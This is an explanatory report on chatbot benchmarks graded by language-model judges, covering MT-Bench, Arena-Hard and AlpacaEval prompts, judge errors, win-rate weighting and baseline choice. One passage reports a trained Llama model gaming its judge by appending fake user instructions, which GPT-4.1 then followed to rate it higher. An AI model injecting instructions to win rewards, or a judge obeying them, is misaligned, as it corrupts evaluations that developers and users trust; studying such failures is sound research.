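# Hand-written judge prompts for chatbot evaluation: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and the comparison with learned evaluators

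## Why language models are used to grade chatbots

MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are chatbot benchmarks in which a language model does the grading. Researchers ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions, then give its answers to a second model with a hand-written instruction to score them or to pick the better of two. This method is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Researchers adopted it in 2023 as a cheap substitute for human opinion, and it is now a standard way to compare chatbots.

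### Questions without an answer key

Many older benchmarks ask questions with one right answer. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, is multiple choice, so a short program can mark it by checking which letter the model picked. But people ask chatbots for all sorts of things that have no answer key. Suppose somebody types "How do I get blood out of a cotton shirt?" and two chatbots reply:

- Answer A: "Rinse it under cold water, rub in a little soap and wash as usual."
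- Answer B: "Soak the shirt in cold salt water for an hour, then wash it. Keep it out of the dryer until the mark has gone, because heat sets the stain."

Both answers are decent advice. A program that looked for an exact match with a stored answer would probably fail them both. Counting shared words, as the older metrics BLEU and ROUGE do, is not much better. If the stored answer were A, B would score badly because they share only five words. A copy of A with "hot" in place of "cold" would score well, matching 13 of 14 words, even though following it could ruin the shirt.

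*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) rejected both metrics for open-ended questions for these reasons. Newer metrics use a neural network to compare the answer with the reference, but they still need references. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is hard to collect enough of them to cover every valid answer.

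Zheng and colleagues also argued that tests with answer keys barely distinguish a chatbot that people like from the raw model underneath it. Their example compares LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, with Vicuna-13B, their chatbot built from it. Both correctly said that the money supply grows when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The follow-up question asked how this affects daily life, with three examples. LLaMA produced three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, chose Vicuna's answer and described it as accurate. Most people would surely prefer that answer too, but GPT-4 missed a mistake in it. Vicuna wrote that the bond purchases might raise mortgage rates, when they normally lower them.

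### How Chatbot Arena collects human votes

Automatic methods are meant to match human opinion, which is expensive to collect. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford, 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and take a little over ten hours, with crowd workers paid $21 an hour. GPT-4 did the same job for $13.60 in about 24 minutes.

The best-known source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, a free public website that opened in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the better model, "tie" or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. The site filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after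 the names appear do not count. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the wins and losses into one rating for each model. Arena's November 2026 guide, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, describes the same basic steps.

Arena asks voters to choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten because Chiang and colleagues thought it too difficult to hold so many strangers to one grading scale. Later data suggest they were right to worry. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Voters became harder to please, with the share of "both are bad" votes rising from 15.5% to 23.3% in the fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years. But they went on preferring the same models, and the stronger model's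 share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

Chatbot Arena has changed its name twice. LMSYS, the research group that created it at UC Berkeley, moved it to its own website, which became known as LMArena (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In January 2026 the company that now runs it shortened the name to Arena. Research papers use all three names. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. On 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard showed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). The whole platform, which also ranks image and video generators, has collected more than 82 million votes, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*.

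Live voting on the Arena is not much help to a developer who has trained two versions of a model and wants to know by the afternoon which is better. In early 2024 the Arena was getting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day across more than 50 models, and had gathered an average of about 8,000 votes per model. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) called live voting infeasible for developers who need frequent evaluations, even though several of them had helped build the Arena.

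### Judges, prompts and rubrics

A *judge* is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. The *judge prompt* is the set of instructions on what to consider and how to report the verdict. For the shirt question, a simple judge prompt might be: "Compare the two answers for helpfulness and accuracy. Reply A, B or tie." A script adds the question and the two answers, sends everything to the judge, and receives a verdict such as "B".

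That is a *pairwise comparison*. In *single-answer grading*, the judge sees only one answer and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10 for A, then scores B in a separate run. Zheng and colleagues note that comparing every model with every other soon becomes unwieldy. With 20 models, there are already 190 pairs. Single scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift when the judge changes. The team also tried giving the judge a reference solution, mainly for mathematics.

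AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard avoid comparing every pair of models by comparing each tested model with the same *baseline model*. This gives a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, with some rule for ties. AlpacaEval, for instance, gives each model half a win if their answers are identical.

"Helpfulness and accuracy" in the example is a *fixed rubric*, one hand-written set of criteria used for every question in the benchmark, whether it asks for a sonnet or a sorting program. A *per-question rubric* could be much more specific. For the shirt question, it could give one point for mentioning cold water and another for the warning about heat, so B would get both points and A only one.

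A *learned evaluator* gets its standards from examples. Its developers collect many pairs like A and B with people's choices between them, or judgments with known right answers, and train a model to reproduce those choices or judgments. The developers don't have to define what makes an answer good, but this also makes it harder to find out what the model has learned.

The two approaches overlap, because a judge with a hand-written prompt has probably also learned from human preferences. Zheng and colleagues expected GPT-4 to judge roughly as people do because developers often train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. However, this training was meant to teach the model to write good answers rather than grade them.

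### From Vicuna to Arena-Hard v2.0

The judge prompts of today's benchmarks go back to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which introduced a chatbot that had cost around $300 to train. The announcement came out on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The team had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, kept ten from each, collected answers from five chatbots and asked GPT-4 to score them out of 10. Vicuna got 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and the headline included the phrase "90%* ChatGPT Quality". In the note for the asterisk, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

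In that post, the score out of 10 that GPT-4 gave an answer evidently depended on which other chatbot's answer appeared next to it. GPT-4 scored Vicuna on the same 80 questions each time, but Vicuna's total was 704 when its answers appeared next to those of Alpaca, a weaker chatbot, and 638 when they appeared next to ChatGPT's.

Much the same team followed with MT-Bench in June 2023. It again has 80 questions in eight categories, but this time the researchers wrote them by hand and gave each a second turn. In one, the chatbot must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The researchers also compared GPT-4's judgments with human votes, and reported that they agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

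AlpacaEval, released the same year, has 805 mostly simple instructions and scores a model by its win rate against a baseline. Its documentation recommends it for quick checks during development but advises against using it for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

By 2024 the best chatbots had similar scores on MT-Bench. Li and colleagues found that the benchmark could separate only 22.6% of pairs among 20 leading models with statistical confidence. Their replacement, Arena-Hard, uses prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. They sorted 200,000 of these prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They then discarded the low-scoring prompts and sampled two from each of 250 topics. The resulting 500 prompts separated 87.4% of pairs, at a cost of about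 $20 per tested model. Version 2.0, released in 2025, has newer baselines and a set of creative-writing prompts.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, give the original settings of the four benchmarks, here with AlpacaEval in its second version:

| Benchmark | Questions | What the judge does | Baseline model | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | scores one answer from 1 to 10 | none in this mode | GPT-4 |
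| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | picks one of two answers | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | compares two answers on a five-step scale | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | compares two answers on a five-step scale | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

### Who uses these benchmarks in 2026

Large companies can get human votes on a model before its release, because the Arena lets them enter unreleased models under codenames. The automatic benchmarks matter more to groups that cannot easily do that. JudgeArena, which Lushtaku and colleagues published in August 2026, is a free tool that runs all four, plus a translated version of Arena-Hard in 23 languages. It is intended for developers in the early stages of a project, or those who need to track quality across many languages and tasks.

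The team's own trial compared eight small models with downloadable weights, including Olmo, Apertus, EuroLLM and Qwen, with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge. Qwen3.5-9B came first on everything. It won 81% of the time on Arena-Hard v0.1 and 50% on v2.0; for Olmo-3-7B-Think the figures were 53% and 15%. Even models of this size can now beat the old baseline. (The tool uses its own judge prompt, so these numbers do not line up with the official leaderboards.)

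JudgeArena can also estimate an Arena rating without new human votes. The researchers took 2,000 recorded battles between 20 models and replaced the human verdicts with the judge's. The resulting ratings were off by 54 points on average. That error may be small enough for the small models in the trial, whose estimated ratings ran from 357 to 1,103, but it is too large for ranking the leaders. On 22 November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on the Arena's text leaderboard.

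Some evaluation software also keeps old settings. EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, still runs Arena-Hard v0.1 by default with a GPT-4 Turbo version from November 2023 as judge and the March 2023 GPT-4 as baseline. On the November 2026 leaderboard, those two models ranked 284th and 307th. EvalScope's version of AlpacaEval also doesn't support the correction for answer length that AlpacaEval applies by default. Scores that two papers report under the same benchmark name can therefore measure rather different things.

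Even with identical settings, a verdict can be hard to interpret. A judge may prefer answer B about the shirt because it warns about heat, or because it is twice as long. A benchmark score adds up hundreds of such verdicts. What does a score from a hand-written judge prompt measure, and would an evaluator trained on people's choices measure it any better?

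## What the prompts tell the judge to do

MT-Bench's main judge prompt is a single paragraph of about 150 words. A script places it before the question and the two answers, and the judge model relies only on this text and what it learned in training. Arena-Hard's prompt is nearly twice as long and tells the judge to answer the question itself before comparing the two answers. AlpacaEval, by contrast, takes a verdict of only one token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step, often a word or part of a word.

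### MT-Bench's six factors

The pairwise prompt, which Zheng and colleagues print in full, tells the judge to be impartial and to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. The judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must compare the answers in a short explanation before giving its verdict. It must not let the order or length of the answers influence it, or favor "certain names of the assistants". This presumably refers to the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", since the prompt gives no other names.

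The judge gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie, so that a program can find it after the explanation. This works only if the judge sticks to the format, which weaker models in 2023 often didn't. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies were unusable, depending on the prompt, often because it wrote something like "Answer A is better than answer B" instead. Newer judges rarely have this problem. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) sent 17,000 judging requests to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and got a readable verdict from all but four.

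The prompt doesn't define or rank the six factors. It introduces them with "factors such as", so the list isn't complete. If one answer is thorough but contains an error, and the other is thin but correct, the judge has to decide which is better. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined several qualities into one measure, and suggested that later benchmarks separate them. They also wrote that they had largely neglected safety. None of the factors covers harm, so a judge could mark down dangerous advice only by treating it as unhelpful or inaccurate.

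The judge is also told to reward depth and level of detail but ignore length, and these instructions conflict. In the blood-stained shirt example, answer B adds that heat sets the stain, which should earn it credit, but it is also twice as long as answer A. A careful judge could reward the extra information and disregard the extra words, but detail takes up space, so a judge that rewards it will usually choose the longer answer anyway. Telling a judge to ignore something also doesn't guarantee that it will. GPT-4 often changed its verdict when the same two answers swapped places, despite being told to ignore their order.

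Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's votes with those of human experts, who were given the same vague criteria. The experts' voting page listed the six factors and the three prohibitions in almost the same words, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly, which GPT-4's prompt lacks. The humans and GPT-4 may therefore have agreed partly because they were given nearly the same instructions.

The prompt for single-answer grading keeps the six factors and the short explanation, but asks for a rating from 1 to 10. It drops all three prohibitions. Order and names don't matter when there is only one answer, but length still does. Nothing now offsets the credit for detail. The prompt also doesn't describe what a 4 or an 8 looks like. The only number it gives besides the ends of the scale is a 5, in an example of the format.

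Neither prompt contains sample judgments. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of the pairwise prompt with three examples, showing a win for A, a win for B and a tie. With these examples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders 77.5% of the time on pairs of very similar answers, up from 65.0%. But the longer prompt cost four times as much, and its verdicts matched human votes about as well as before. The researchers also worried that the examples might introduce new biases, so they left the examples out.

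### Judging a two-turn conversation

Every MT-Bench question has a follow-up, so a judge comparing two chatbots must read two questions and four answers. Zheng and colleagues first tried splitting the turns between two prompts, but GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier answer that a follow-up referred to.

In one case, the user asked for five ways to turn famous artworks into interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan, with a budget, for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and Assistant B's was the *Mona Lisa*. Each wrote a plan for its own second example, as the user had asked. But GPT-4 treated the *Mona Lisa* as the second example for both assistants, and gave the win to B on the grounds that A had planned for the wrong artwork.

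The researchers addressed this by showing the judge both full conversations in one prompt, first A's with the user and then B's, with the speaker marked at each turn. They report that this greatly reduced such mix-ups, but don't say by how much.

The MT-Bench paper says the judge is told to focus on the second question. One of the printed single-answer prompts contains that instruction, but the printed pairwise prompt doesn't. Anyone who copies the pairwise prompt may get a judge that weighs both turns.

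Arena-Hard v0.1 avoids the problem because Li and colleagues removed every multi-turn conversation when they selected its questions from Chatbot Arena.

### Arena-Hard's sequence of steps

Arena-Hard's prompt takes the judge through the comparison in a fixed order:

1. Write its own answer to the user's prompt before judging the other two.
2. Compare both answers with its own, and identify and correct any mistakes.
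3. Consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise.
4. Consider creativity and novelty "when needed".
5. Identify any important information that is missing.
6. After an explanation, choose one of five labels: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

Unlike the MT-Bench prompt, the Arena-Hard prompt defines its main criteria. A helpful answer responds correctly or follows the instructions, a relevant one contains only parts that connect with or suit the question, and a concise one is clear and "not verbose or excessive". Accuracy, which MT-Bench lists as one of six criteria, is part of Arena-Hard's definition of helpfulness and also comes up in the instruction to correct mistakes.

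The prompt no longer lists "depth" and "level of detail", and conciseness now counts in an answer's favor. But the judge must also look for missing information, which can favor longer answers. On the shirt question, answer A is more concise, but only B has the warning about heat. The prompt still doesn't tell the judge how to weigh conciseness against missing information.

The definition of helpfulness includes an unusual rule that the judge should consider asking for clarification more helpful than guessing when the user's prompt is ambiguous. This is sensible advice for a chatbot, but the benchmark has only one turn, so a model that asks a good question gets no reply and can't show whether it could have used the answer. The rule probably matters less because Li and colleagues favored specific prompts when they built the benchmark.

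Arena-Hard's prompt also omits MT-Bench's prohibitions. Li and colleagues instead run every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, to control for order, and can adjust statistically for length and formatting afterwards. This seems better than telling the judge to ignore these factors, since it doesn't depend on the judge following the instruction.

A judge prompt can set priorities. Yorke replaced Arena-Hard's criteria with a version that put factual and technical accuracy first. Code, calculations and reasoning had to be correct, even if the other answer was more helpful. The new criteria barely moved the tested model's overall score, but they changed more individual verdicts than rerunning the original prompt did.

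Arena-Hard v2.0 has two versions of the judge prompt. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reprints both. The version for the 500 hard prompts has the same wording as in v0.1. All of these prompts are about coding or mathematics, according to Yorke, so it makes sense for the judge to attempt them first.

The version for the 250 creative-writing prompts does not ask the judge to write its own answer, because a story by the judge would be a poor standard for judging other stories. The judge only compares the two answers with each other. The rest of the text is almost unchanged, so some instructions are odd for fiction. The judge must still correct "inaccurate information" and reward conciseness, and it should consider creativity only "when needed".

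### AlpacaEval's one-token verdict

According to Lushtaku and colleagues, the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0 outputs only a single token, "m" or "M", to indicate which of the two answers is better, with no explanation.

AlpacaEval uses that token to measure how strong the preference is, not just which answer won. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it might produce. AlpacaEval weights the preference by the probabilities of the two letters. If the judge gives "m" a probability of 70% and "M" 30%, the first answer gets a 70% preference. Arena-Hard instead records the strength of a preference through the words "slightly" and "significantly" in the judge's verdict.

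A one-token verdict also takes little compute, but it leaves the judge no space to work through a problem before answering. This matters less for AlpacaEval's mostly simple instructions than it would for Arena-Hard's programming tasks. When Yorke shortened Arena-Hard's prompt to ask for only the verdict label, many more verdicts changed than when the original prompt was rerun, and most of those changes turned a win into a tie. The shortened prompt also dropped the instructions to write an answer and check for errors, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause.

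JudgeArena, the toolkit from Lushtaku and colleagues, uses its own format for all its benchmarks. Under the default prompt, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and users can choose whether it explains the scores before giving them. The researchers turned explanations off in their trial of eight small models.

### Why the judge solves the problem first

In 2023, GPT-4 graded answers incorrectly on many problems it could solve. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $280. One chatbot gave $115 and the other gave $295. With the default pairwise prompt, GPT-4 correctly calculated the three amounts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them to get $295 and judged the second chatbot correct. When the researchers gave it the question alone, it answered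 $280.

The same thing happened with a logic puzzle about the prices of apples, oranges and bananas. Two chatbots gave the same wrong answer, and GPT-4 called both accurate, although it solved the puzzle correctly when given only the question. A language model bases each new token on all the preceding text, which in these cases included the chatbots' mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem step by step before comparing the answers. In the second, they had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate request, without seeing the chatbots' answers, then pasted its solution into the judge prompt as a reference. They tested both remedies on ten mathematics questions with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, judging each pair in both orders. They counted a trial as a failure if GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct.

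| Prompt | Failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 |
| Judge solves the problem first | 6 |
| Judge sees its own separate solution | 3 |

This is a very small experiment, and both remedies also replaced the six factors with just "correctness and helpfulness" and told the judge to identify and correct mistakes. Those changes may account for some of the drop from 14 failures to 6. The two remedies share the same criteria, so they are easier to compare with each other, but a difference of three trials doesn't prove much. The count also leaves out cases where the judge rejects a right answer.

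One of the published examples contains both errors, even though the judge had instructions to solve the problem first. The question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds when x is between −15 and 5, so the integers run from −14 to 4, which makes 19.

Assistant A gave only the answer, 19. Assistant B split the problem into two cases, found the correct range, listed the integers from −14 to 4, and then miscounted them as 20. The judge's supposedly independent solution repeated B's two cases nearly word for word and made the same miscount. The judge then chose B for having "the correct and more helpful response".

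GPT-4 solved the question differently when given it alone. It split the range at −5 and counted ten integers from −5 to 4 and nine from −14 to −6, for a total of 19. As a judge, it had evidently copied B's solution instead of working out its own.

Because the judge writes its reference solution before seeing the chatbot's answer, it can't copy the chatbot's mistakes into that solution. It can still make a mistake of its own, and would then grade against a wrong reference. Zheng and colleagues used a reference-guided prompt for some of MT-Bench's scores. With that prompt the judge considers correctness and helpfulness, while with the ordinary one it considers all six factors, so the benchmark doesn't apply quite the same criteria to every answer.

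Arena-Hard uses the other remedy, in which the judge writes its own solution after seeing both chatbots' answers. Li and colleagues say they chose this to make the judgments more consistent. It can require the judge to generate more text, because each tested model needs 1,000 judgments, two for each of the 500 prompts, and the judge writes a new solution every time. A stored set of 500 references would serve for all models. But many of the prompts have no single right answer, and a judge might rely too heavily on a fixed reference.

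Even a good solution from the judge doesn't help if the judge fails to use it. Li and colleagues print one complete judgment, for a prompt that asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music in letters and numbers. The judge first composed its own tune in 3/4 time, with the correct three beats in each full bar. It then found no significant mistakes in either chatbot's tune and rated GPT-4's slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, mainly because its structure was more traditional. But both tunes were labeled 4/4, which means four beats in a bar, while GPT-4's bars have two beats and GPT-3.5 Turbo's have three.

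Current models are much better at arithmetic than the GPT-4 of 2023, but a newer judge can still copy from the answers it is grading. Liu and colleagues found a case with GPT-4.1 as the judge on Arena-Hard v2.0. A user had asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. A small Llama model that the researchers had trained with rewards from another judge wrote a script, then added fake user instructions to write exactly that script, under particular headings, with "done" as the last word.

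GPT-4.1, the judge, began with its "own answer", as the prompt requires. That answer was the Llama model's script, under the headings from the fake instructions, and it ended with "done". GPT-4.1 then marked down the answer from o3-mini, the baseline model, for ignoring requirements the user had never set, and declared the Llama model significantly better.

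## How verdicts become a leaderboard score

A judge's verdict covers one answer or one pair of answers, so a benchmark combines hundreds of verdicts into one number for each model. MT-Bench takes a plain average. Arena-Hard counts some wins three times, fits a statistical model and adds an error margin. Its scores also depend on the baseline model that every tested model is compared with.

### MT-Bench's average of 160 grades

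MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and humanities and social science. One mathematics question asks for f(2), where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and then for an x that makes f(x) = 0. The first answer is 0, so a model that gets it right has already found the second answer, x = 2.

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the tested model's answers to both turns of all 80 questions, and the model's score is the average of those 160 grades. Averaging makes a weakness in one category easy to miss. A model that gets 3 on all 20 mathematics answers and 9 on the rest still averages 8.25.

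Zheng and colleagues also compared models in pairs on these questions. Because the judge's verdict could change with the order of the answers, they ran every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and declared a winner only if the judge preferred the same answer both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie. They also mention running each comparison once, with the answers in random order, and relying on a large number of comparisons to average out the effect of order.

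### From Arena-Hard's labels to a win rate

Arena-Hard v0.1 compares each tested model with a baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It collects two verdicts per prompt, for a total of 1,000 per model. Each verdict is one of five labels, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse".

Arena-Hard's code counts a slight win as one win and a significant win as three by default, though users can change the three. A tie gives each side half a win. Li and colleagues wanted significant losses to count more so that the scores would separate models better.

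Suppose a model has answered only five prompts, which makes ten judgments:

| Verdict on the tested model | Judgments | Wins for the tested model | Wins for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tie | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slightly worse | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Significantly worse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

The model has 11.5 of 16 weighted wins, a win rate of 72%. If all wins counted the same, it would have 5.5 of 10, or 55%.

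The weights also affect the score when the verdicts from the two orders disagree. If a model wins significantly when its answer comes first and loses slightly when it comes second, MT-Bench counts a tie, while Arena-Hard counts three wins and one loss. Swapping the order still helps over the whole benchmark, because the tested model and the baseline each come first 500 times.

The effect on real scores is large. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists averages of the same benchmark's verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently with equal steps between the five labels. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, averages 0.668 there but has a win rate of 79.2% on Li and colleagues' leaderboard. Claude 3 Haiku, which is weaker than the baseline, averages 0.460 and has a win rate of 41.5%. Arena-Hard's method puts both models further from the halfway mark. It can also change the order of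 models. A GPT-4 Turbo version from January 2024 leads Athene-70B on the leaderboard, 78.0% to 77.6%, but Athene-70B leads on the plain averages, 0.665 to 0.654.

JudgeArena's judge scores both answers from 0 to 10. Instead of fixed weights, JudgeArena uses a smooth curve to convert the two scores into a probability that the first answer is better. Scores of 10 and 9 give 57%, and scores of 10 and 1 give 94%. When Lushtaku and colleagues estimated Arena ratings from these verdicts, keeping the probabilities gave clearly smaller errors than recording only which answer won.

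### The Bradley-Terry model

Arena-Hard then fits the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that Chatbot Arena uses for its ratings. It gives every model a single strength number and assumes that only the difference between two strengths affects who wins. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time. The software finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable.

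On Chatbot Arena, models meet different opponents, so the formula gives more credit for beating a strong model than for beating a weak one. In Arena-Hard v0.1, every model faces the same baseline, so its strength depends only on its own results. Its fitted win rate is therefore its share of the weighted wins, which is 72% in the example, and simple division would give the same number. The formula becomes useful when researchers add terms for length and formatting, or let models face more than one opponent.

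### Bootstrap intervals

A different set of 500 prompts would give a somewhat different win rate. Bootstrapping estimates how different it might be without new prompts. Arena-Hard's code draws records at random from its list of wins, losses and ties, returning each one before the next draw, until it has drawn as many records as the list contains. Some records come up several times and others not at all. The code recalculates the win rates from this sample, repeats the process 100 times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

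For GPT-4o, that range was 77.3% to 80.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked one place higher with 79.3%, but its range was 77.2% to 81.3%, so the leaderboard doesn't show which is better. Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly behind them, as its range ended at 74.5%. The baseline always scores exactly 50%, with no error margin.

The bootstrap ranges are probably too narrow, because the code stores a significant win as three records and treats them as separate judgments. It also treats the two orders of one prompt as unrelated. If every verdict were "significantly better" or "significantly worse", the tripling alone would shrink the range by a factor of about 1.7. Li and colleagues used these ranges to calculate that Arena-Hard separates 87.4% of model pairs, so that figure may be a little high.

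Chatbot Arena's operators have since stopped bootstrapping their own leaderboard. They released *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, which calculates the intervals directly from a formula. This and other changes made it more than 30 times as fast as the old code.

### How BenchBuilder picks the questions

Li and colleagues selected Arena-Hard's prompts with an automatic process they call BenchBuilder. It removed duplicates, conversations with several turns, and prompts that weren't in English. It then sorted the remaining prompts by topic, using an OpenAI model to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts about similar things, and a clustering program to group the lists.

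The seven qualities that GPT-4 Turbo looked for were worth one point each:

- Does it ask for a specific, well-defined output?
- Does it require knowledge of a particular field?
- Is it complex, with several parts or levels?
- Does it require problem-solving?
- Does it require creativity?
- Does the answer have to be technically accurate?
- Does it relate to a real-world application?

The prompt "Yo, what up my brother" scored zero out of seven. A question about who was president of the US in 1975 scored four, and an exercise about an accelerating airplane scored six, lacking only creativity. A request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video had all seven qualities.

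Arena-Hard kept only prompts that scored at least six points and dropped every topic with an average score below five. It then picked 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random. The whole process cost about $500.

In a check on 200 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings agreed with the majority vote of three other language models 85.6% of the time. The check didn't use human ratings.

The selected prompts are quite different from what most people ask. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, and only 17.9% had six or more of the qualities. Topics like "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low, while game development and mathematical proofs scored high.

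To find out how much the selection mattered, Li and colleagues drew two random sets of 500 prompts from those 75,000 and tested the same 20 models on them. In this experiment, they judged each prompt only once, with the baseline's answer first. They compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Model pairs separated |
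|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.95 | 80.5% |
| Random set 1 | 0.65 | 74.7% |
| Random set 2 | 0.73 | 76.3% |

The gap was even larger with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Scores on 250 selected prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.46 for 250 random ones. A good part of Arena-Hard's success therefore comes from its questions rather than its judge prompt.

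The random prompts matched the Arena ranking less well, which is surprising because they are more like the ones that Arena users vote on. The judge still separated almost as many pairs of models on them, so it had fairly clear preferences, but these differed from the voters'. Perhaps most models answer easy prompts correctly, so the judge decides on smaller differences that matter less to people.

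### What changed in Arena-Hard v2.0

Arena-Hard 2.0 has a different baseline for each of its two sets of prompts, so a model's two win rates are hard to compare. A model that gets 50% on both matches o3-mini at hard problems and Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing, but it isn't necessarily equally good at both.

The judge can differ too: the code uses GPT-4.1 by default, but the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5.

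The new version is much harder for small models. In Lushtaku and colleagues' trial, four of them had win rates of 24%, 20%, 13% and 7% on v0.1, but 4%, 2%, 2% and 1% on v2.0. Most of the error margins on v2.0 overlapped, so a developer won't learn much from it about how models of this size compare. Both the prompts and the baseline changed, and it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from each.

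### Why a middling baseline works best

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that a very strong baseline causes problems even for good models. They tried 22 baselines, which they call "anchors", on Arena-Hard v2.0. They had five judges, all models with downloadable weights, compare every possible pair among 22 models on all 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 judgments. For each judge, they made one ranking from all the pairs and 22 more that each used only the comparisons with a single baseline.

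They measured how well these rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the results for some of the baselines were:

| Baseline | Tau with the all-pairs ranking | Tau with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| o3-mini | 0.95 | 0.49 |
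| Qwen3 32B | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the 22 models and the worst baseline. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was the second-worst baseline by the all-pairs measure. The best baselines were models of middling strength.

A baseline that beats nearly every model does little to rank them, just as two club players' losses to a grandmaster don't show which of them is better. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. The researchers call a prompt informative for two tested models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share of any baseline. The figure for o3 would be even lower without the "slightly" and "significantly" labels, because two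 models that both lose can still get different labels. So o3-mini, which Arena-Hard v2.0 uses as the baseline for its hard prompts, was a good choice for these 22 models.

Uninformative prompts make a benchmark effectively smaller. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a simple statistical test needs to detect a difference between two models 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

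| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | All prompts needed with o3-mini | All prompts needed with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

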